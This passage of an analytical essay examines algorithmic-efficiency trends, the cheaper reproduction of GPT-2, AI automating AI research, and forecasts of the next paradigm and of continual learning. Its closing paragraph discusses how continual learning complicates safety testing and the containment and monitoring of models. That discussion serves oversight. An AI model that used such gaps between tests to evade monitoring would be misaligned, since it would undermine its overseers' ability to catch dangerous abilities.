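The difference in the averages is large, but it is weak evidence for that conclusion. Wissner-Gross picked the key dataset for each result in hindsight, and datasets tend to be young because people keep replacing or updating them. Watson's documents, for example, count as one year old because IBM had updated them the year before. If a field adopts a new standard dataset every five years and every team uses the newest, a result at a random moment will use a dataset that is 2.5 years old on average, even if data never limited progress. That is close to his average of 2.7 years.

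The ages of the algorithms depend just as much on the choice of date. Wissner-Gross traces the Atari agent to Q-learning, which was 23 years old in 2015. DeepMind's own version of Q-learning, with the features that made training stable, dates from 2013, so it was two years old, the same age as the collection of games.

The table omits compute. Deep Blue ran on purpose-built chess chips, and AlexNet's graphics cards had been on sale for about two years when it won in 2012. Judged by age, chips would look like the limiting input too. The table also leaves out datasets that led to no breakthrough, and it measures each lag only from when the dataset was ready. Fei-Fei Li's team began ImageNet in 2007, but Wissner-Gross counts from 2010, so the four-year lag excludes the years spent building it. Someone who wants to speed up a method by collecting data also has to spend time building the dataset.

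He also made a roughly testable prediction that, with the right training data, the existing algorithms and hardware might already be enough for machines to write long creative works and pass standardised exams within a few years. Machines can now do both, but they use the transformer, which appeared in 2017, and far more compute. His explanation fits ImageNet and robot learning well, but not diffusion or state-space models, which were not short of data.

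### How fast training becomes more efficient

Better methods can also reduce the compute needed to reach a given result. Researchers measure this as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method needs half as much compute for the same result. A laboratory's "effective compute" is its actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

Ho and colleagues estimated the trend from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They compared how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, an older collection. Their formula adds the passage of time to the scaling law for model size N and training data D:

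loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the publication date in years, and the other letters are constants they fitted to the data. A later model therefore behaves as if it were larger and trained on more text than it was. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. After a year, a laboratory would need only about 35% as much compute to reach the same loss. Even so, the team found that growth in actual compute had improved the models more than better algorithms had.

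Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since become more doubtful about such numbers. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, his best guess for the yearly gain is 10 times, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. This is higher than his study's threefold gain partly because it includes post-training and better data. He also reports that a recalculation with newer data widened the study's range to 1.5–64 times a year.

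The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. If laboratories with more compute also have better methods, their advantage can appear in the fit as progress over time. According to Ho, the economist Parker Whitfill has shown that correcting for this could make the trend up to nine times slower. The essay still treats a severalfold gain each year as likely because several approaches support it, but those approaches mostly rely on the same limited public data.

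If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, should be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho does not think the two models' designs differ nearly enough for that. He attributes most of the gap to better data and to a few inventions that become more valuable as training runs grow.

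### Improvements that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that last explanation with experiments. They first ran ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. To see how much each component contributed, they replaced one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss.

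| Component | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the 2017 version | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer function at the nodes | 1.17× |
| Different schedules for the step size | Under 1.05× |

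Multiplying the separate gains overstates their combined effect. For four components that changed after 2017, the product of the gains was 3.55, but reverting all four together made the network only 1.33 times less efficient. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which may run worse than the original Model T because the rest of the car suits a different engine.

Next they trained transformers and LSTMs, the older recurrent networks, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The loss above an estimated minimum of 1.9 fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformers and C^−0.067 for the LSTMs, where C is compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

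The transformer's advantage grows with compute. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 1.39, the ratio of their exponents (0.093/0.067). The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's therefore grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

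An improvement of this kind, whose benefit grows with the compute used, is scale-dependent. The switch to Chinchilla's balance between model size and text is another, because the earlier advice did little harm in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the scale of notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Efficiency multiplied by | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
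|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 | 100% |

The logarithmic scale is appropriate because the gains multiply. Together, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023 that the team derives from the earlier study. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many small inventions might explain the rest.

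The total is a very rough estimate. The team extrapolated the curves to about 100,000 times the compute used in the experiments, and small errors in the exponents grow over that distance. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning at each size. The two scale-dependent changes remained the largest part of the total in all these checks, so that finding is more reliable than any of the multipliers.

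Their share may even be too low. The team assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only a few of a network's many parts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains that grow with compute, though they disagree on the size. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰.

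These results mean that a yearly rate of progress can reflect growth in compute as well as new inventions. Suppose a laboratory invents nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with ever more compute. By the team's calculation, its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Working from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but only every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the slower trend also comes from the single switch to transformers.

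Part of the transformer's advantage therefore appeared only as laboratories built larger clusters. This supports Astral Codex Ten's argument that existing clusters would speed up a new method, provided the method also depends on scale and somebody recognises it. Suppose a new method is only as efficient as the incumbent at 10¹⁷ FLOP, but its advantage then grows as fast as the transformer's did. A small test would give researchers no reason to continue, yet at 10²² FLOP the method would be more than 80 times as efficient as the incumbent.

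### What made GPT-2 cheaper

Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. The later figure is for nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source language model, which slightly beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. Willison (2026) reproduces Karpathy's announcement. In 2024, an earlier Karpathy project reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672 (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). Willison's *nanochat* describes the first version of nanochat.

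| Training run | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 32 Google TPUs | 168 hours | About $43,000 |
| Karpathy's reproduction (2024) | 8 Nvidia H100 GPUs | 24 hours | $672 |
| First nanochat (2025) | 8 Nvidia H100 GPUs | 12 hours | About $290 |
| Improved nanochat (January 2026) | 8 Nvidia H100 GPUs | 3.04 hours | About $73 |

The cost of training a model to match GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold each year. The last three runs used the same kind of machine, so the eightfold fall in training time between them must come from software, methods and data. The comparison is inexact because the runs did not all use the same test for matching GPT-2.

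In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold fall might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

Only the first factor rests on a measured trend, a 30% yearly rise in arithmetic per dollar. Byrnes chose the others as plausible values that give the right product, so the calculation shows that his account is possible but does not confirm it. The large factor for data is reasonable because GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational text, and the comparison used tests of knowledge and reasoning.

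The breakdown is part of a wider argument that steady exponential trends in efficiency mix together very different things. Byrnes sorts progress in language models into five kinds:

- **Learning algorithms.** Apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's correction, he credits them with perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- **Long texts.** Techniques such as compressed keys and values matter a great deal, but he knows of no good way to measure them as efficiency.
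- **Fitting programs to particular chips.** This work never ends because the chips keep changing, but it has a ceiling, since a program cannot use more than 100% of a chip's speed.
- **Data.** This includes experts' examples and the output of larger models.
- **New abilities.** Human feedback and reinforcement learning change what a model can do, and he does not count them as efficiency.

Gains from chip-specific work are easy to count twice. If a laboratory buys more chips, the average speed of its chips may fall from 60% of their maximum to 40% before engineers restore it to 60%. Counting that recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms, on top of the growth in compute, would overstate progress.

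One reader of the post pointed out that published figures show little change in how fully large training runs use their chips: 30% in 2019, 46% for a Google model in 2022 and about 40% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Byrnes, who had allowed for up to a 20-fold gain from fuller chip use, revised the post to stress that much of the work on chip use only keeps efficiency from falling as clusters grow.

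The same reader objected that Gundlach's team had tested only a handful of more than 40 inventions, and that one it left out, an optimiser called Muon, roughly doubles efficiency. The team answered that its study stops in 2023. Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5× to 10×.

Others doubted that anyone can separate data from algorithms. AlphaGo Zero learned from games that it generated itself, so its better data came from a better algorithm. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems raises the same difficulty, because the problems are of little use without a method for learning from them. These objections weaken Byrnes's categories more than his conclusion. A forecaster who extrapolates the 600-fold fall still has to ask which of its causes can continue, and how many would apply to a method that doesn't learn from text.

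The falling cost is also weak evidence of how long discovery takes, because Karpathy knew from the start that GPT-2's performance was possible, which design would reach it and how to measure success. The $73 excludes the cost of all the experiments that found the improvements.

### What speeds up a new method and what slows it down

Cheaper experiments and shared software help people try a method. Nanochat has about 8,000 lines of code, mostly in Python with PyTorch, and anyone can run it on a rented machine. Many of its improvements came from a public competition to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that the number of staff at leading laboratories doubled or tripled each year between 2022 and 2025.

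In a 2018 remark quoted by Byrnes, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could get close to the best results of 2017 in three years if they had 2017's hardware, data and general software tools. The slow start of diffusion models is evidence against this, since the chips, software and images were available years before anyone found the right design. But very few people were looking for that design, while Christiano imagined a motivated team with a large budget. The example therefore shows that available inputs are not enough if hardly anyone uses them.

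But convincing tests have become larger, because a method now has to be shown to work near the size of the best models, and that size has grown faster than the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3 times a year in the world's stock of AI chips, and of 4 to 5 times a year in the compute used for notable training runs. If both trends continued and research kept its share of the chips, the number of full-sized runs it could do would fall by between a sixth and a third each year. Small experiments are cheaper than ever, but they cannot show whether a method works at scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that changes often look good in small runs and disappoint in large ones.

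Better data can make a small test misleading in the same way. Forethought describes a study claiming that filtering out poor text helps when compute is limited but hurts when there is enough. But Forethought also argues that large runs make a scale-dependent method easier to recognise. If nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, even a badly tuned one would by now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. More compute therefore helps laboratories that can afford large runs find such methods, but does little for an academic group that can't.

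The incumbent keeps improving while a rival matures. If the incumbent's efficiency triples every year, a rival that starts with a tenfold advantage but doesn't improve loses its lead in about two years. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the lead lasts one year. Rivals usually improve too, and they can borrow many of the incumbent's improvements, but a rival with a new training signal may first have to build its own data or practice environments.

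Abundant compute and tools have probably shortened the last stage most. Image diffusion and reinforcement learning for reasoning both went from breakthrough to routine use in about a year or less, while convolutional networks and transformers took four or five years. The earlier stages depend more on whether somebody finds the missing technique.

### AI systems that do AI research

If AI systems could find the missing techniques, they would shorten the stage that chips and frameworks have helped least. Cunningham and colleagues review the evidence up to September 2026. In a survey by METR, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's researchers estimated that it made them about four times as productive. A controlled study in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers, so either the tools have improved a lot or people overestimate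 how much they help.

Other measures show a similar trend. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to try next in research with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Models also tend to beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they still fail at most complex debugging.

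A larger question is whether this help feeds on itself. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues call the loop self-sustaining if progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, that requires

return to research × gain in research per capability point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The team assumes that both triple every year, so the return is 1. Capability points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The figure of 6.5 means that ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points. The condition then holds if one extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

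Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold.

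The threshold itself depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Changing only that rate in their formula gives:

| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× (a doubling every 13 months, Forethought's figure for fixed compute) | 0.58 | 26% |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

At the fastest rate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. A doubling of productivity, the top of METR's range, adds only about 4% per point, which is too little in every row. The lowest rate is arguably the most relevant, because the question is what happens if compute stops growing, but it comes mainly from one switch of architecture. The loop is therefore probably not self-sustaining, but this finding is not secure.

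AI may also speed up only some parts of research. It does best where a program can check the result quickly, such as making a kernel faster, and does worse at judging a new architecture, which takes large and expensive runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe what follows if the compute costs of two necessary processes add up:

1 / overall efficiency = 1 / efficiency of the first + 1 / efficiency of the second

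If both processes start with an efficiency of 2, the overall efficiency is 1. Making the second process 100 times more efficient raises the overall figure only to 1.98. Because Amdahl's law applies here too, no further gain in that process can raise it above 2. The team expects such gains to produce a spurt of progress that stalls until AI also improves the other process.

The same limit applies to the six-year project. Suppose the two years not spent on training runs consist of one year of data collection and one of programming and analysis. If training becomes ten times faster and AI makes the programming and analysis four times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.65 years, more than half of which is data collection.

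## What forecasters infer about the next paradigm

Some researchers think language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. They expect AGI to need a new paradigm. Forecasters who accept this for the sake of argument still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, partly because they expect different inputs to be scarce once somebody has the idea behind the new paradigm.

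### Seven years from AlexNet

The simplest estimate of how quickly a new paradigm could mature uses deep learning as a precedent. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and by 2019 OpenAI had trained GPT-2, with over a billion parameters. Deep learning therefore took about seven years to go from one surprising result to an industry with its own chips, software and training courses. A successor would inherit much of what deep learning had to build, including trained researchers, data centres, experts in splitting work across thousands of chips, and investors used to spending millions of dollars on one training run. On this argument, it should mature in less than seven years.

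Sceptics reply that developer communities grow slowly. A new programming language can take more than ten years to catch on, and companies would also need time to understand the new method and build on it. This objection is weaker if a single company develops the method, since it needs tools only for its own teams. The two sides disagree about whether tooling must spread through the industry before a new method can have large effects.

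Forecasters also disagree about how much of the current tooling would still be useful in the next paradigm. Programs for renting machines and packaging software work for almost any computation, and researchers already use JAX, one of Google's machine learning frameworks, for calculations outside deep learning. But a kernel written for attention is useless to a method that doesn't use it.

The finished cases mostly support the estimate, since all five reached routine use within five years of their breakthrough. Deep reinforcement learning is the main counterexample. It has not reached routine use ten years after AlphaGo's victory, even though the field already had GPUs, frameworks and rich sponsors. The estimate also starts at a breakthrough, so it leaves out the time a new idea takes to reach one.

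### Lindy's law

In May 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten tried to estimate how long it would take to find the idea behind the next paradigm. He started from what two critics of language models think is missing. Yann LeCun expects that the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be a language model, so Alexander looked for a change as big as the transformer, which was then nine years old. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which suggested a change as big as deep learning. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, 16 years earlier.

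He then applied Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. Here the thing that lasts is the gap between two breakthroughs. Suppose today is a random moment in that gap. There is a 25% chance that we are in its last quarter, in which case the remaining wait is less than a third of the time already past. The same reasoning for any other fraction gives

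P(wait > t) = T / (T + t)

For the transformer, T is 9. A 25% chance of a shorter wait means that 9 / (9 + t) = 0.75, so t is 3 years. For deep learning, the same calculation gives 5.3 years, which Alexander rounds to five. The table also includes two landmarks from his list that he does not use for forecasting.

| Landmark | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
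|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 | 16 | 48 |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Models that reason before answering (2024) | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 6 |

In forecasts based on Lindy's law, the choice of landmark matters far more than the formula, and the law provides no way to tell which landmark is right. The forecast is a 25% chance of AGI within 20 years if AGI needs a change as big as multi-layer networks, but the same chance within eight months if another step like reasoning would be enough.

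The assumption that today is a random moment is also questionable, but changing it has little effect on the forecast for the early years. If breakthroughs like the transformer instead arrive at random, once every nine years on average, the time since the last one is irrelevant, and there is a 25% chance of another within 2.6 years, close to Alexander's three. The two forecasts differ much more over longer periods. The chance of a breakthrough reaches 90% after 21 years with random arrivals, compared with 81 years under Lindy's law.

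Alexander considers whether the easy ideas have already been found. He thinks growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this and keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Because AI research has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon contribute to it, he expects the next paradigm sooner than the law suggests.

### Is the scaling already done?

The three years cover only the invention of the new method. Alexander adds almost no time for its development because he thinks laboratories have already done the scaling up. If development instead took five years, as it did for the transformer, there would be a 25% chance of a developed new paradigm by 2034 rather than 2029, and the chance of having one within ten years would fall from 53% to 36%.

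Astral Codex Ten also argues that a new paradigm might cause no visible delay. While language models keep improving with scale, laboratories have little reason to risk money on a rival paradigm. If that improvement stopped, they would be confused for a few months while they tried the proposals they already had, and then progress would resume.

That argument works best for a method that uses the same data and hardware as language models, much as reinforcement learning for reasoning did when laboratories added it to existing models. But a method that nobody has funded may also lack data, efficient kernels and a reliable recipe. For example, a huge cluster would not have sped up recording RT-1's demonstrations. Alexander treats compute as the one input that takes years to assemble, and his forecast fails if the next method is short of something else.

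### Byrnes's short final stage

Steven Byrnes expects a long search for the idea behind the next paradigm, followed by very rapid development. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away. Once the new paradigm does anything impressive that language models can't do, he thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) will follow within two years. He defines ASI as a system that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

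He guesses that this last step would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, which a team of 15 could do in at most two years. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress with language models, implies millions of person-years for the same step.

Byrnes's first premise is that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar repeating units and, he believes, runs more or less one learning algorithm. That algorithm must be simple enough for a small genome to specify, and it let people invent farming, science and rockets without any change in design. He expects the next paradigm to copy or reinvent this algorithm.

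The second premise is that a brain-like system would have to work everything out from experience rather than imitation, as AlphaZero did with chess. Byrnes points to deaf children in Nicaragua who created a sign language with its own grammar, though no adult had taught them one. A language model gets most of its ability from predicting text that people wrote, so it becomes useful early but has trouble going beyond human knowledge. A system that learns from experience would look useless for a long time. By the time it could use language and do intellectual work that language models can't, nearly all its parts would have to be in place, so little work would remain.

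He also expects training to need very little compute. He guesses that a human-level system could learn from scratch on something like one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the compute that laboratories used for language models in 2022. Improvements would then be quick to test, and he expects a complete training run to take perhaps two weeks.

Finally, Byrnes argues that a slower transition would require some input that is hard to increase. The shortage of that input would have to keep the system below ASI through hundreds of person-years of experiments while still allowing it to do impressive things. He cannot think of such an input. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in about 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

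The seven cases give reasons to doubt this last step. Researchers often fail to see a bottleneck before they reach it, as happened with the mistaken advice on model size and with MiniMax's hybrid. That Byrnes couldn't think of a rate-limiting input is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Experience is one candidate for the next bottleneck, because a system that can't gain much by imitating people needs something to practise on. AlphaZero could practise on a perfect simulator of chess. A brain-like system could read text and write programs at high speed, but to learn to run a company, it might have to wait months for results. Byrnes would answer that the system doesn't need this knowledge in advance, since people also learn to run companies by doing it. He describes ASI as a system that can figure out things it doesn't yet know.

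Diffusion models partly fit his pattern. They showed little promise for five years, then improved rapidly for two. But their developers still had to ease other shortages during those two years, and the models did not exceed human ability across all fields.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks that weaker versions of the new paradigm would come first and would already be useful. A simple idea can take a long time to develop. He points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research.

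He expects an early version to be inefficient. To match the best experts and beat them at particular tasks, it might need about 1,000 times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime. Laboratories would run it on their largest clusters anyway. More than a year before anyone could train ASI on a gaming GPU, he expects some laboratory to have a system that automates large parts of AI research.

The two views imply very different training runs. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* cites the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP for the compute in a human lifetime, or 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years. Such estimates are rough. The table below assumes that a data-centre GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Its first row takes Chinchilla's compute as the 2022 standard and divides it by 1,000.

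| Assumption | Training compute | Time on one GPU | Time on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 17 days | 14 seconds |
| Cotra's median for a human lifetime | 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 years | 7 hours |
| 1,000 times less efficient than the brain | 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 years | 290 days |

In the first two rows, existing clusters could train the system easily, as Alexander supposes. In the third row, one run would occupy a very large cluster for most of a year, so compute would limit how fast a laboratory could improve the method. Making the method 1,000 times more efficient would take over six years if its efficiency tripled every year, or three years if it rose tenfold every year. But both rates come from language models, and Byrnes argues that the sources of their gains, especially their dependence on data and compute, would not apply to a brain-like system.

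Greenblatt also argues that laboratories would combine the new method with language models and train it on human examples as well as experience. This would make it useful sooner and its effects more gradual. Given these points, he expects the transition to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

Byrnes doubts that the combination would work. He imagines adding a module to a woman's brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard other people say in the same situation. He thinks the module would interfere with her learning, because she would repeat an odd remark instead of asking what it meant. Greenblatt answers that imitation in language models is more than repetition. A model trained on a large collection of other people's programs gets better at many tasks that those programs do not contain.

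Another argument for gradual progress is that evolution built the human brain in small steps. If each step was useful, researchers who copy the brain should also find useful parts along the way. But researchers don't have to follow the same order. The steam engine developed from simpler working machines, but someone who copied a modern one part by part might have nothing that ran until the last part was in place.

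Past cases favour Greenblatt's view that new paradigms are combined with older ones, because reasoning models, linear-attention hybrids and robot models all incorporate parts of earlier systems. The best example for Byrnes is AlphaGo Zero, which played better than its predecessors without learning from human games. But DeepMind had already built strong Go programs that did learn from them, so the public saw a gradual advance.

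Byrnes and Greenblatt therefore disagree mostly about compute efficiency. If the first version that can do something new is already efficient, two years may be enough. If it needs 1,000 times too much compute, its developers will need time to make it more efficient and will have a useful but limited system in the meantime.

### Longer forecasts

Alexander's calculation covers a single breakthrough. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that the first AGI will combine a set of significant ideas about intelligence, and that researchers must find many of them in sequence because one insight makes the next possible. It also claims, though not very strongly, that people do not yet have enough of these ideas.

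Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how many ideas are still missing. Suppose each idea takes nine years on average and arrives at random, and work on one can begin only after the previous one is complete. The chance of finishing within ten years is 67% for one idea, 31% for two and 10% for three. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, therefore concludes only that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years. He worries that people trying to reduce the risks from AI focus too much on plans that help if AGI comes sooner.

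More chips would do little to speed up this sequence if each step depends on a rare insight. More researchers might help, but only if several groups could work on different ideas at once. The seven cases include both parallel and sequential work. Separate groups developed the parts that diffusion models later combined, while the methods for training AlphaGo Zero depended on years of earlier work.

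Ege Erdil, who worked at Epoch AI before co-founding the start-up Mechanize, also has a long forecast, but for a different reason. In 2025 he argued for timelines of several decades, and he has estimated that a system able to fully replace a remote worker will arrive around 2045. He thinks AI has advanced mainly because laboratories used far more compute, and that new algorithms often depended on the larger experiments this allowed. He thinks a lack of compute would soon limit AI systems that do research too, because even clever researchers need to run experiments.

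He also expects that closing the remaining gaps, such as carrying out long projects coherently, will take much more compute. The growth in METR's time horizons since then is evidence against part of this view, although even the longest is still much shorter than the months a remote worker may spend on a project.

Erdil and Byrnes disagree most about the size of the experiments that matter. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which staff could not replace frontier-sized experiments, supports Erdil if the next method resembles the transformer. It provides little evidence about a method that trains on one GPU. Erdil's argument also allows for faster progress if companies keep building chips and power plants quickly, but a sequence of hard ideas could delay even a lab with unlimited compute.

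### Continual learning

Developers normally stop changing a language model's weights before they release it. The model can then use information in its prompt or look up saved notes, but a month of work for a company doesn't change its weights. In that month, an employee would have learned the company's habits and remembered which approaches failed. Continual learning would let a model do the same by updating its weights during use.

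Some forecasters consider this the main ability that language models lack. Byrnes makes it a defining feature of his brain-like paradigm. If it instead turned out to be another training stage for existing models, the change would be much smaller, closer to the addition of reinforcement learning in 2024.

The oldest obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Training a network on new material changes weights that it also uses for old material, so it can lose what it knew. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley taught a model new facts, then tested it on a separate set of general questions. Ordinary training on all the weights lowered its score by 89%. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, lowered it by 71%. They then used a model with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts activated unusually strongly. Its score fell by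 11%, and it learned as much.

Other researchers have trained models to write their own study notes. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had a model rewrite a passage as notes and then trained it on them. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers. The model's accuracy on questions about the passages, answered without the text, rose from 33% to 47%. It still forgot earlier passages as it learned later ones.

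In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported progress on learning skills from examples, using a model as its own teacher. One copy has a worked example in its prompt, and the other learns to respond the same way without it. The model learned several skills one after another without losing the earlier ones. But the method works less well for anything far beyond the model's present abilities, because the teacher copy has to be able to follow the example.

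These tests suggest that forgetting is becoming less of an obstacle, but they cover fairly small collections of facts and skills, so they do not show that a model could learn from a year of varied work. A shortage of reliable feedback may be harder to fix, because a model at work often receives no clear signal of whether it did well.

Training on everything the model writes would not solve this. If it samples words exactly according to its own probabilities, training on the new text will, on average, leave it unchanged. If it picks likely words more often than those probabilities imply, as many systems do, training makes its output less varied. Suppose it gives two possible words probabilities of 70% and 30%, and its sampling method squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 100%. The first word then makes up 84% of the new training examples. After two more rounds of training and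 sampling, it makes up 99.9%.

A better approach is to train only on finished work that a person or a machine has checked. A laboratory could collect the work of a million copies of one model and train the next version on the best results. People similarly pass on knowledge by turning laboratory notes into papers and textbooks. This approach needs no new paradigm and may be good enough for companies that release a new model every few months.

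Byrnes thinks the model would eventually fail on open-ended problems, because it would learn some uncaught mistakes as facts and then make further mistakes based on them. If he is right, a lab would need a different learning algorithm. Greenblatt is less concerned about whether a model learns directly on the job or trains on practice tasks it has built, since he thinks the second approach could get much the same result.

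Learning speed matters too. If a new employee needs ten examples of a task and a model needs 1,000, few companies will supply that many. The model's developer could instead pool examples from many customers, but many firms would not want competitors to benefit from their private data. Giving each customer a separate copy of the model would avoid this problem but require more storage. A full copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 customers would need 140 terabytes. Small sets of added weights take much less space, but each customer's set would still need retraining or conversion whenever the developer replaced the underlying model.

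Continual learning would also make safety testing harder. *Foom & Doom 1* points out that a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. A developer can test a model with fixed weights before release and expect its abilities to stay roughly the same, apart from what new tools or prompts add. If the weights keep changing, the developer has to keep testing after release, and a dangerous ability could appear between tests. Laboratories paused training in 2026 because they could not yet contain and monitor models that learned only in restricted environments. A model that keeps learning after release would need similar safeguards at every customer's site.
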